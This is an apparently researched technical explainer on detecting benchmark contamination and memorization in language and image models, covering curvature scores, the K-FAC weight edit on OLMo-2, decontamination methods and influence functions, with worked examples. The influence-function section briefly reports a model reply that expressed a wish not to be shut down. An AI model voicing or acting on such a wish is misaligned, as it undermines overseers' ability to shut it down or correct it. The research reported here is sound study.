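Curvature around validation images, which the network had not trained on, kept rising throughout training. By the end, a memorized image may therefore have lower curvature than a new one, and an auditor who took high curvature as a sign of memorization could mistake the new image for the memorized one. The per-sample learning coefficient may be more reliable here. Adam found that, at high temperatures, the estimate for mislabeled digits kept rising during training while the estimate for normal digits stayed level.

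### Hard examples score high too

Both scores are also high for examples that are merely rare or ambiguous. When Adam trained the digit classifier without any wrong labels, the highest-scoring images were mostly misshapen or hard to read, and the lowest-scoring ones were generic. Garg and colleagues found high curvature around unusual handbags, dark clothes with little contrast, and digits that could be a 4 or a 9. A network may well have memorized some of these, but the scores can't distinguish them from difficult images that the network classifies by a general method.

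An arithmetic experiment in the same post had a similar result. It used Adam to train a transformer on addition modulo 10 and multiplication modulo 29. Multiplication by zero had the lowest scores, and multiplication problems with two-digit answers had by far the highest. The scores ranked the problems sensibly by difficulty but didn't show which answers the network had memorized. Part of the gap between the tasks may also come from the sampling data, in which the addition problems were repeated to give both tasks equal weight. That would have taken about eight copies of each addition problem, and by the earlier formula extra copies lower a score.

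An audit that uses complexity scores to find and remove memorized items could raise the model's benchmark score instead of correcting its inflation. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which the model has memorized 20, and another 200 are hard. If the complexity score flags all 20 memorized items and half of the hard ones, only 20 of the 120 flagged items are memorized. Removing the flagged items would mainly make the benchmark easier.

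Wrong labels also differ from leaked benchmark answers, which are usually correct. Garg and colleagues found that many of the images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels, including 36 of the top 60 in CIFAR-100 when they trained without weight decay. But their method missed many duplicates whose labels agreed, and they think the network didn't need to memorize those. Copies of a leaked item agree with one another, so they are closer to the duplicates the method missed.

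### Comparing contaminated and clean items of equal difficulty

To test these scores for benchmark audits, researchers could split a benchmark at random, add one half to a model's training data, and train a matching model without that half. The random split makes the two halves equally difficult on average. Scoring each item in both models would then show how much its score changes when a model trains on it.

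No such test of a per-example complexity score appears to have been published as of December 2026. The closest is Braun's study of activation probes, which found no reliable sign of contamination even in deliberately contaminated models. Braun also proposes a follow-up that would train on between 0 and 32 copies of the item itself, the item in test format, a paraphrase, or the source document. The follow-up is planned to take around 100 hours on a graphics processor, so computing time is not much of an obstacle to a similar test of complexity scores.

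A random split is no longer possible for a benchmark that is already public. Braun suggests estimating each item's difficulty from the share of a panel of uncontaminated models that get it right, then comparing items of similar difficulty. Matching on difficulty matters because easy items are often shorter and follow a standard template, which also makes them more likely to recur online. However, it is hard to establish that the panel models are uncontaminated.

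Even after matching for difficulty, if contamination makes the model more accurate on the leaked items, any score that depends on the answer may just be detecting the higher accuracy. Braun makes this objection to probes that read the answer, and it also applies to a coefficient computed from the loss on the answer. Researchers should therefore also compare items on which the model has the same loss, and check whether the complexity score identifies leaked ones better than loss does. A new score would be most useful for items with only one to four copies, since loss alone worked well on heavily copied questions in Wei and colleagues' models.

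*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) takes another approach to difficulty, comparing accuracy on each item's original wording with accuracy on a paraphrase that requires the same skill. One could compare complexity scores for the two wordings in the same way, without a second model. But Singh's LeakScale experiment found that gains from memorization can persist after rewording, so a small difference between the two scores would not rule out memorization.

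Difficulty may also affect how much a model memorizes. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* leaves open whether harder benchmarks, such as the competition mathematics test AIME, need more leaked copies for the same gain. If they do, the model would have memorized fewer of the hard items, and those items would have high complexity scores partly because they are hard. An average over the benchmark could then hide a real effect of memorization, so the experiment would have to vary both item difficulty and the number of copies.

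## Removing the weights used for recitation from OLMo-2

Researchers can remove the weights a model uses to recite memorized text and check which abilities it loses, rather than scoring test items one by one. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their edit nearly stopped the model from reciting its training text and left logical reasoning almost unharmed, but it damaged arithmetic. A benchmark score built on memorized answers should in theory fall after the same edit, but a fall alone would not show memorization, because the edit can also harm arithmetic the model needs for the test.

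### Estimating curvature from activations and gradients

The edit ranks parts of the model by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A full description of curvature needs a number for every pair of weights, or a trillion numbers for a single 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, makes the problem manageable. Suppose a weight matrix receives the activations *a*, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient for the weight that connects input *j* to output *i* is then *g*ᵢ*a*ⱼ. The curvature for two weights is the average product of their gradients over many tokens, and K-FAC assumes that this average splits in two:

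$$\mathbb{E}[g_i a_j\, g_k a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[g_i g_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l].$$

The first set of averages forms a matrix *G* and the second a matrix *A*. The Fisher information *F* is approximated by *F* ≈ *G* ⊗ *A*, where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. *F* measures how much the model's predictions change when the weights change, and is used here in place of the curvature of the loss. In the example, *G* and *A* have only a million entries each. Researchers also use this approximation to compute influence functions for large models.

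Merullo and colleagues collected *G* and *A* from about 20 million tokens of training text. They computed the gradients for tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so the method needs no labels.

Each matrix has a set of special directions, its eigenvectors, and each eigenvector has a strength, its eigenvalue. Pairing an eigenvector *v*ⱼ of *A* with an eigenvector *u*ᵢ of *G* gives one component of the weight matrix, which responds to one pattern in the input and pushes the output in one direction. The weight matrix is a weighted sum of these components:

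$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j.$$

If the eigenvalues are λᵢ and μⱼ, the curvature of the component is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the fewest highest-curvature components needed to reach a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets *C*ᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. For example, if *G* has eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1 and *A* has 5, 4 and 1, the nine products add up to 100. The three largest are 30, 24 and 15, so a target of 60% keeps three components and removes six.

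In OLMo-2, Merullo and colleagues used a target of 60% and edited two MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. MLP blocks are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

The edit removes the components with the lowest curvature, although Garg and colleagues, among others, found high curvature around memorized examples. These results are compatible because the edit uses curvature averaged over many examples, while the other work looked at single examples. The table uses invented numbers for a model tested on 1,000 examples. Each row gives the rise in loss when the weights move a small, fixed distance in one direction.

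| Direction supports | Examples affected | Rise on each of them | Average rise over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memorized item | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| A narrow skill | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| A widely shared skill | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The memorized item's own direction is 50 times as sharp as the shared one for that item, but one-twentieth as sharp when averaged over all the examples. Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of different items largely cancel out. I think it is more accurate to say that averaging dilutes them, because an example can't contribute negative curvature to *F*.

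The middle row shows a problem with using the edit to find memorization. A skill that few examples need also looks flat on average, even if it is a general method. The edit therefore separates widely used weights from rarely used ones, which is not quite the same as separating skill from memorization.

K-FAC can make rarely used directions look even flatter. Suppose an input pattern and a gradient, both of size 1, occur only together, on one token in 1,000. The true average of their product is 0.001, but K-FAC multiplies their separate averages and gets 0.000001.

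Before editing the model, Merullo and colleagues checked that memorized text activates the flatter directions more. At the MLP input in layer 22, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text did. These average differences are modest, so the edit was bound to damage some ordinary processing too.

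### What happened to recitation

Merullo and colleagues collected passages of training text for which the model, given 64 tokens, correctly produced the next 48. They used half of these passages to choose the settings and half for testing. A second test set had 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could supply. Because they chose only text the model could recite, the unedited model scored almost 100% on both test sets.

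They compared their edit with two others. Balanced Subnet is a supervised method that learns which individual weights to switch off, using one list of texts to forget and another to retain. Singular value decomposition (SVD) also splits a weight matrix into components, but ranks them by size and ignores curvature.

| Edit to the 7B model | Training text recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
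|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss in nats, so this is a noticeable increase in loss of 0.18 nats per token. The supervised method worked well on the kind of text it was trained to suppress but much less well on the quotations. It often replaced a memorized passage with the word "measure" repeated.

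The SVD result weakens the case that curvature was essential. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of quotations that survived the two edits differed by about seven out of 512, and SVD did slightly better on the other two measures. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest components of a weight matrix may line up with the most curved ones, but they didn't test this directly. Curvature had a clearer advantage on a 1-billion-parameter version, where 27.7% of quotations survived the K-FAC edit and 39.6% survived the SVD edit.

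The K-FAC edit also did better than SVD on an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. It cut the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share of mislabeled images given their true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. SVD removed as many wrong labels, but it recovered only 58.9% of the true ones and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

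The drop in exact recitation overstates how much the language model forgot. The share of quotations that survived the K-FAC edit was 16.1% when counting only exact matches, but 23.8% when counting continuations at least 75% the same as the original. Given the start of the first Harry Potter novel, the edited model put Privet Drive in London and then continued much as the book does. Changing the position of the text in the prompt also raised the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memories, and they expect some would return with further training.

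### From logic to arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited model on standard benchmarks. Its scores were 95% to 106% of the original model's on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on open-book questions, which come with a source text. They were 74% to 86% of the original's on closed-book questions, which require facts from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. The table gives some individual results.

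| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (true/false logic) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| PopQA from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

The clearest comparison is on TriviaQA, where the model lost 13 points when it had to remember the facts and only 4 when it could look them up. Removing the weights therefore mostly damaged its knowledge rather than its ability to answer questions.

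The published ranges cover only selected tasks, and the full results vary more. Multistep arithmetic, for example, falls far below the range for mathematics. The share of the original score that the model keeps also doesn't account for guessing. On a test of formal fallacies with two possible answers, the score fell from 54% to 52%, which counts as keeping 96% even though guessing would score 50%. The finding about logic is also supported by a puzzle about who is lying, which has two possible answers too, where the model scored 82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after it.

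In one GSM8K problem, the edited model reasoned correctly but got the answer wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and edited models calculated 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original answered 260, and the edited model answered 220. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, attributes the lower mathematics scores mainly to arithmetic mistakes like this one.

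A small loss of accuracy in each calculation would be enough to cause the drop on GSM8K. If each problem takes four calculations and the edited model gets each one right 90% as often as before, it keeps 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of its score. Arithmetic may therefore be less fragile than the drop suggests.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic and don't choose between them. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that it rarely uses for other text. If OLMo-2 has a general method for arithmetic, as Nanda and colleagues' small network did, the weights behind it would go unused on most web text and look flat on average, like the narrow skill in the table.

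Frequency had a similar effect for facts. The edit hardly changed the model's accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but reduced it by up to 78% on the rarest kinds, such as the head of a company. The frequency ranking is rough because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

### Replications and follow-ups

Nobody appears to have independently replicated the language-model result. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a public code project, is meant to repeat the edit on the 1-billion-parameter model, but it lists the original figures as expected results and reports none of its own. It sensibly proposes ranking components by λᵢμⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ² instead of λᵢμⱼ. Setting a component to zero moves the weights by *C*ᵢⱼ, so for small changes the loss rises by about half of λᵢμⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ². The original ranking ignores the component's size, so it can remove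 a large component because the loss is fairly flat in that direction.

The best follow-up so far is *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026), which uses much smaller networks. It computes the Fisher information of each layer exactly, so its results don't depend on K-FAC's approximation. The researchers trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorize. When they kept about 45 of the sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy on the photographs stayed near its maximum while accuracy on the noise fell below 30%. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the photographs from the noise in this way.

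The data used to compute the curvature also mattered. In a second classifier, trained with 10% of its labels wrong, the sharpest directions across the whole network favored correct labels when Bernstein and colleagues computed curvature only from correctly labeled images. When they included the mislabeled images, those directions no longer separated correct labels from wrong ones. An auditor can't remove leaked benchmark items from the sample without knowing which they are, though they would normally make up far less than 10% of a sample of web text.

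Removing flat directions can also improve skill. Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The transformers first got better at new rules, then got worse as they memorized the rules used in training. Removing flat directions from one MLP block recovered about half of the lost performance, while removing them from the adjacent attention layer only made performance worse.

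Their mathematical model explains why the edit sometimes removes useful information. It mixes informative features with *d* features of pure noise, each with variance 1. If *m* is the effective number of training examples, an informative feature stands out from the noise only if its variance is above

$$1 + \sqrt{d/m}.$$

With 100 noise features and 400 examples, the threshold is 1.5, so an edit that removes the flattest directions would also lose some of the information from a useful feature with variance 1.3. When few labels are wrong, this loss outweighs the benefit of the edit, and it is best to remove nothing. With 10,000 examples, the threshold is 1.1, which is below that feature's variance. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the separation may look different in larger models and don't present their results as a method for editing them.

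*CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to add information to a language model instead of removing it. It confines each change to low-curvature directions, where it should disturb the model's other abilities least. If adding a fact in these directions affects little else, it makes sense that a model's rarely used facts are there too.

### Using the edit as a contamination test

If the K-FAC edit cuts a model's benchmark score by a third, the model may have memorized the test answers, or the questions may depend on rare facts or arithmetic. OLMo-2 had trained on GSM8K's training problems but, according to the audit of 25 models described earlier, not on its test problems. The edit still cut its test score by 23 points, so an auditor who attributed the drop to leaked test answers would have wrongly reported 23 points of inflation.

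Testing a model on new arithmetic problems doesn't fully rule out memorization. Merullo and colleagues generated their own two-digit addition and subtraction problems, and the edited model did much worse on those too. But there are only 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, and a table of all the answers takes about 61,000 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters could easily store that table, so it could have memorized the answers even to problems that didn't come from a benchmark.

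The edit also requires some text that the model is known to have memorized. Merullo and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and cutoffs and used such passages to pick the best, a step they hope a better understanding will make unnecessary. If a model's training data is secret, an auditor could use famous quotations instead, because anyone can check whether the model recites them. But the best layers to edit for suppressing quotations may not be the ones that hold benchmark answers.

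Comparing two models by how far their scores drop would also be risky, because training settings affect the edit, just as they affect quantization. In the image classifiers, stronger weight decay usually separated memorized images from ordinary ones more sharply. Goodfire calls the method immature and says it can be heavy-handed.

No published work seems to have tested the K-FAC edit on a model contaminated with half of a benchmark. Per-example complexity scores have not been tested this way either. Researchers have run similar tests on other methods for correcting a contaminated model, with mixed results.

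Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, looked for neurons that produce inflated scores. They fine-tuned contaminated and clean versions of the same base model and found the neurons whose activity differed most between them. From these they chose the neurons that affected the contaminated model's score but not the clean one's. In Llama 2 7B, there were about 5,000 of these, or 1.4% of all neurons. To test a model, they replaced the activity of these neurons with the base model's. The table shows accuracy on half of the GSM8K test set.

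| Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on | Before replacement | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| These test questions, 5 copies | 80.0% | 30.2% |
| Reworded test questions, 5 copies | 46.5% | 26.8% |
| GSM8K training problems | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| General instructions | 20.2% | 21.5% |

This is much closer to a working contamination test than anything yet shown for the K-FAC edit. The heavily contaminated model lost 50 points, while the model trained on general instructions lost none. The same neurons also worked when the leaked benchmark was MAWPS, another set of arithmetic word problems.

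But the method needs the base model, and finding the neurons requires training contaminated and clean versions of it. The base model must also be clean, which Zhu and colleagues assumed but could not confirm. The replacement also removed 6.5 points from the score of the model trained on GSM8K's training problems. That model was not trained on the test questions, so its higher score counts as skill by the definition used here. Zhu and colleagues regard those points as an unfair advantage from familiarity with the benchmark's format.

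*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) avoids the need for a clean model. Sun, Zhan and Gales trained five contaminated versions of Llama 3.2 3B on the same data in different orders. Training order should affect memorized answers more than answers the model can work out, so the probabilities of memorized answers should vary more between versions. For each question where the probabilities vary, the method multiplies the probability of the correct answer by 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation across the five versions. With σ = 0.2, a probability of 0.70 becomes 0.42.

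On the leaked half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the contaminated model scored 60.6%, against 43.4% for a model that had not trained on it. The correction brought the contaminated model's score down to 43.7%, within 0.3 points of the clean model's, but it also cut the score on the other half, which the model had never seen, from 42.2% to 30.0%. With other versions of the method, including ones that retrain the model, the score on the unseen half was between 33.1% and 36.4%.

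An auditor who saw only the clean half would have wrongly concluded that 12 points of its score came from contamination. Subtracting the 12.2-point drop on the clean half from the 16.9-point drop on the leaked half gives 4.7 points, but the true inflation was 17.2.

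## Tracing answers to training data with influence functions

A drop in score after an edit to the weights can't show where the lost answers came from. A more direct test is to take an item out of the training data, train the model again and see whether it still gets the item right. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define memorization by this test. For training example *i*,

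$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

These are probabilities because training is partly random, for example in the starting weights, so a model trained on the same data can get the item right in one run and wrong in the next. The table shows two invented examples.

| Question | Right when trained with it | Right when trained without it | Memorization |
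|---|---|---|---|
| What is 17 + 26? | 99% | 97% | 0.02 |
| In what year did a certain small library open? | 96% | 4% | 0.92 |

If training on one question doesn't help with the other, a model trained on both would score 97.5% on this two-item benchmark, and one trained on neither would score 50.5%. The inflation is then 47 points, the average of the two memorization scores. An auditor wants almost exactly this number, and Singh's LeakScale experiment measured an average of this kind.

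Leaving out one image at a time requires too many training runs, about 5 million for 50,000 images and a standard error of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images. Each image was then missing from about 30% of the networks, so they could use the same runs for every image. This still took 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.

### Why accurate models memorize rare cases

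On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Training without them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The memorized images therefore helped the network classify images it had never seen.

Feldman and Zhang also measured influence, the same difference computed for a test image instead of the training image itself. On CIFAR-100, they found 888 test images for which the presence of a memorized training image of the same class raised the chance of a right answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 774 of them, only one training image had an effect this large. Removing the influential training images cut accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%.

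These results support Feldman's earlier theory about rare cases. Suppose a training set contains 100 odd images, each the only one of its kind. Half are rare but correctly labeled, such as a bobsled seen from an unusual angle, and half are mislabeled. The network can't distinguish the two groups. Memorizing a wrong label barely reduces accuracy on new images, because few of them resemble the mislabeled one, while memorizing a rare image with a correct label helps the network recognize others of its kind. Memorizing all 100 therefore gives the highest accuracy.

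Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, so some test images were effectively contaminated. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those mostly linked similar images from different sets.

### Deriving the influence formula

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out an example without training again. They come from classical statistics. Let *J* be the average training loss. At the trained weights θ\* the loss is at a minimum, so its gradient ∇*J* is zero. Now give one training example a little extra importance ε, so that training minimizes *J* + ε*L*<sub>train</sub>. At the new minimum,

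$$\nabla J(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta) = 0.$$

If the weights have moved only a short distance Δθ, then ∇*J* is approximately *H*Δθ, where *H* is the Hessian, the full matrix of curvatures. Solving for the movement gives Δθ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*<sub>train</sub>. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test question gives the change in that loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx \varepsilon\,\big(-\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_{\text{train}}\big).$$

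The expression in parentheses is the influence. The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights, *H*⁻¹ makes that push larger in directions where the loss is flat, and the test gradient converts the movement into a change in loss. In a dataset of *N* examples, adding another copy of the training example corresponds to ε = 1/*N*, and removing it corresponds to ε = −1/*N*. A negative influence means the training example helps with the test question.

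A model that always predicts its single weight, *w*, shows how good the approximation is. Its loss is ½(*w* − *y*)² when the right answer is *y*. If the training answers are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best *w* is their average, 4, and *H* is 1. The gradient is −6 for the training answer 10 and 3 for a test question whose answer is 1, so the influence is −3 × 1 × (−6) = 18. Removing the 10 should therefore change the test loss by −18/4 = −4.5. Retraining without it moves *w* to 2 and lowers the test loss from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4. The estimate is off because the formula is accurate only for small changes to the training data, and removing one example in four is not a small change.

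A training example's influence on its own loss estimates how much the model has memorized it. This estimate is large when the example pushes the weights in directions where the average loss is flat. That fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that memorized text relies more on such directions.

### Scaling the formula to language models

For a model with 52 billion parameters, *H* would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Earlier methods avoided writing it out but took perhaps thousands of steps for each question, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. The formula also requires the gradient of every training text that might matter. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

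Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They replaced *H* with EK-FAC, a refined version of the K-FAC approximation described earlier. They also added a small constant to every curvature, a step known as damping, because *H* has no inverse if the loss is completely flat in some direction. For each question, they multiplied the test gradient by the inverse once and reused the result for every training text. They processed dozens of questions together, so they had to compute each training gradient only once per group.

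A few texts had far more influence than the rest, but the total was spread over many texts. Grosse and colleagues concluded that typical model behavior doesn't come from memorizing a handful of texts. In larger models, the influential texts also had a more abstract connection to the output. When an assistant's reply expressed a wish not to be shut down, the 20 most influential texts for an 810-million-parameter model shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. The most influential text for the 52-billion-parameter model was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer is sorry to lose its crew.

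Word order mattered greatly, which was less expected. A training text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. An answer key that prints each answer before its question might therefore get a low influence score.

### Facts and procedures in Cohere's models

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method to ask whether models retrieve their answers to mathematical questions or work them out. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 reasoning questions. Each reasoning question required doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of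 a line or solving a linear equation.

They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

(The 7.4% stands for two questions, which would be 5% of 40.)

For reasoning questions, the influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation. Code or mathematics for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. Ruis and colleagues inferred that the models were applying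 procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers.

The overlap between questions is the strongest evidence for this. Ruis and colleagues tried control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and the overlap mostly disappeared. The missing answers are weaker evidence, because an answer has to be in the 5 million documents before it can rank highly. In a random subset of the documents, the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a complete answer for only one. For the slope and equation questions, they found answers to only three steps. All of the larger model's reasoning questions were about slopes or equations, so its 0% may mainly reflect a lack of answers in the sample.

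The study also left out fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers. This is a serious gap for benchmark contamination, since models have less time to forget data from late in training. Ruis and colleagues note that a model can overfit to leaked items that appear often enough, and they don't claim that contamination is harmless.

Later work applies influence functions to fine-tuning data. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) reports that mathematics examples improve code reasoning and vice versa, and that hard mathematics and easy code examples help most. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) scores fine-tuning examples by whether they push a model toward its right or its wrong answers on 500 MATH problems.

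### Do influential documents contain what the model learned?

In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues object that earlier researchers, including Ruis and colleagues, never verified that highly ranked documents had the relevant property. For a controlled test, they trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and matching models on the same text without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the full model got a question right, the removed sentences must have made the difference, and a good influence method should rank them highly.

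Results for grammar varied widely. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the target pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but at most 30% did for words like "himself". A simple keyword search reached 100% for those words. Facts were harder to trace. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one.

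Nobody can work out a country's capital by reasoning, so the model must have learned these facts from text. Yet most of the top-ranked sentences didn't state them. So if the most influential documents don't contain an answer, that is only weak evidence that the model reasoned its way to it. The models in this test were much smaller than Cohere's, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each one only once, so the percentages may not hold for other models. Removing the relevant sentences cut accuracy on well-supported facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, which suggests that the models could learn or guess many of these facts from other sentences.

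### Losses that rise and fall together

Influence also has a close connection to the learning coefficient. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, take the random weight perturbations used to estimate that coefficient and record how the losses on two examples vary together. Their measure of influence is the negative covariance of the two losses:

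$$\text{BIF} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_{\text{train}}(w),\,\ell_{\text{test}}(w)\big).$$

To see why, suppose training counts one example *r* times instead of once. This multiplies the relative probability of each weight setting by e^(−(*r*−1)ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example, so settings with a high loss on it become less likely. If the test loss is also high in those settings, its average falls. Differentiating the average test loss with respect to *r* gives exactly the negative covariance between the two losses.

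In an ordinary statistical model, whose loss has one minimum and curves upward in every direction, this reduces to the classical formula. The sampled weights then form a bell curve around the trained weights, with covariance *H*⁻¹, where *H* is now the curvature of the total loss instead of the average. For a small displacement δ, each loss changes by approximately its gradient times δ, so

$$-\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\nabla \ell_{\text{train}}^{\top}\delta,\ \nabla \ell_{\text{test}}^{\top}\delta\big) = -\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_{\text{train}}.$$

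In the one-weight model, the total loss has curvature 4, so *w* varies around 4 with variance ¼. The classical formula gives −3 × ¼ × (−6) = 4.5, and the exact negative covariance is 4.47. The difference comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical formula omits.

In neural networks, the loss is usually flat in some directions, so *H* has no inverse. The covariance still exists in this case, and the pull toward the trained weights plays the same role as damping.

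The same loss traces can give both the per-sample learning coefficient and the Bayesian influence. The coefficient is the average rise in one example's loss, and the influence shows which other examples' losses move with it. The loss on an answer stored in its own weights should swing widely and independently of the rest, while losses on questions that share a method should rise and fall together. In principle, this could separate a memorized item from one that is merely hard, which the coefficient alone can't do. However, the losses on copies of a memorized item would also move together.

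Kreer and colleagues retrained small image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and checked how well their method and EK-FAC predicted the resulting losses. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC, and better when the subsets were small. On a language model with 14 million parameters it did worse, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest language models they tried, it was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC, but they didn't compare accuracy there because retraining such models would have taken too much compute. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) has since adopted the method.

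### Many copies sharing the credit

When a benchmark item has many copies in the training data, a memorized answer can show the diffuse influence expected of skill rather than the concentrated influence expected of memorization. Suppose an answer appears on 100 web pages, and a model gets the question right 95% of the time when trained on all of them, 94.9% when trained on 99, and 25% when trained on none. Leaving out any one page lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points, so each page looks almost irrelevant. The 100 individual effects add up to only 10 points, although leaving out all the pages together lowers accuracy by 70.

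In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) showed this with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer pairs. Most questions appeared in only one pair, but 100 appeared in five, once with the true answer and four times with one token of the answer changed. Self-influence in the table is how much training on a pair lowers the model's loss on that same pair.

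| Average | Single pairs | Pairs with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Largest influence divided by the next largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Overlap of the model's answer with the true one (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Self-influence was almost two thirds lower for the group with near-copies, but the model reproduced that group's answers about five times as well. An auditor who looked only at self-influence would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

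In the extreme case, leaving out one example has no effect at all. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves this for a simple model in which any one example of a kind is enough to learn that kind. It also shows that the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over every possible order of the examples, divides the credit equally, so each of 100 copies gets a hundredth. An experiment in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) comes close to this extreme: with eight near-copies in the training data, adding the original changed accuracy by about zero.

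The opposite error is to count the same effect twice. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this can happen when two near-copies each look highly influential and their scores are added. The error depends on the starting point, because adding the first copy may produce the whole effect, while removing one copy when the other remains may change nothing. Either way, an auditor has to estimate the effect of removing the whole group. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of every MBPP item, so such groups are probably the norm for public benchmarks.

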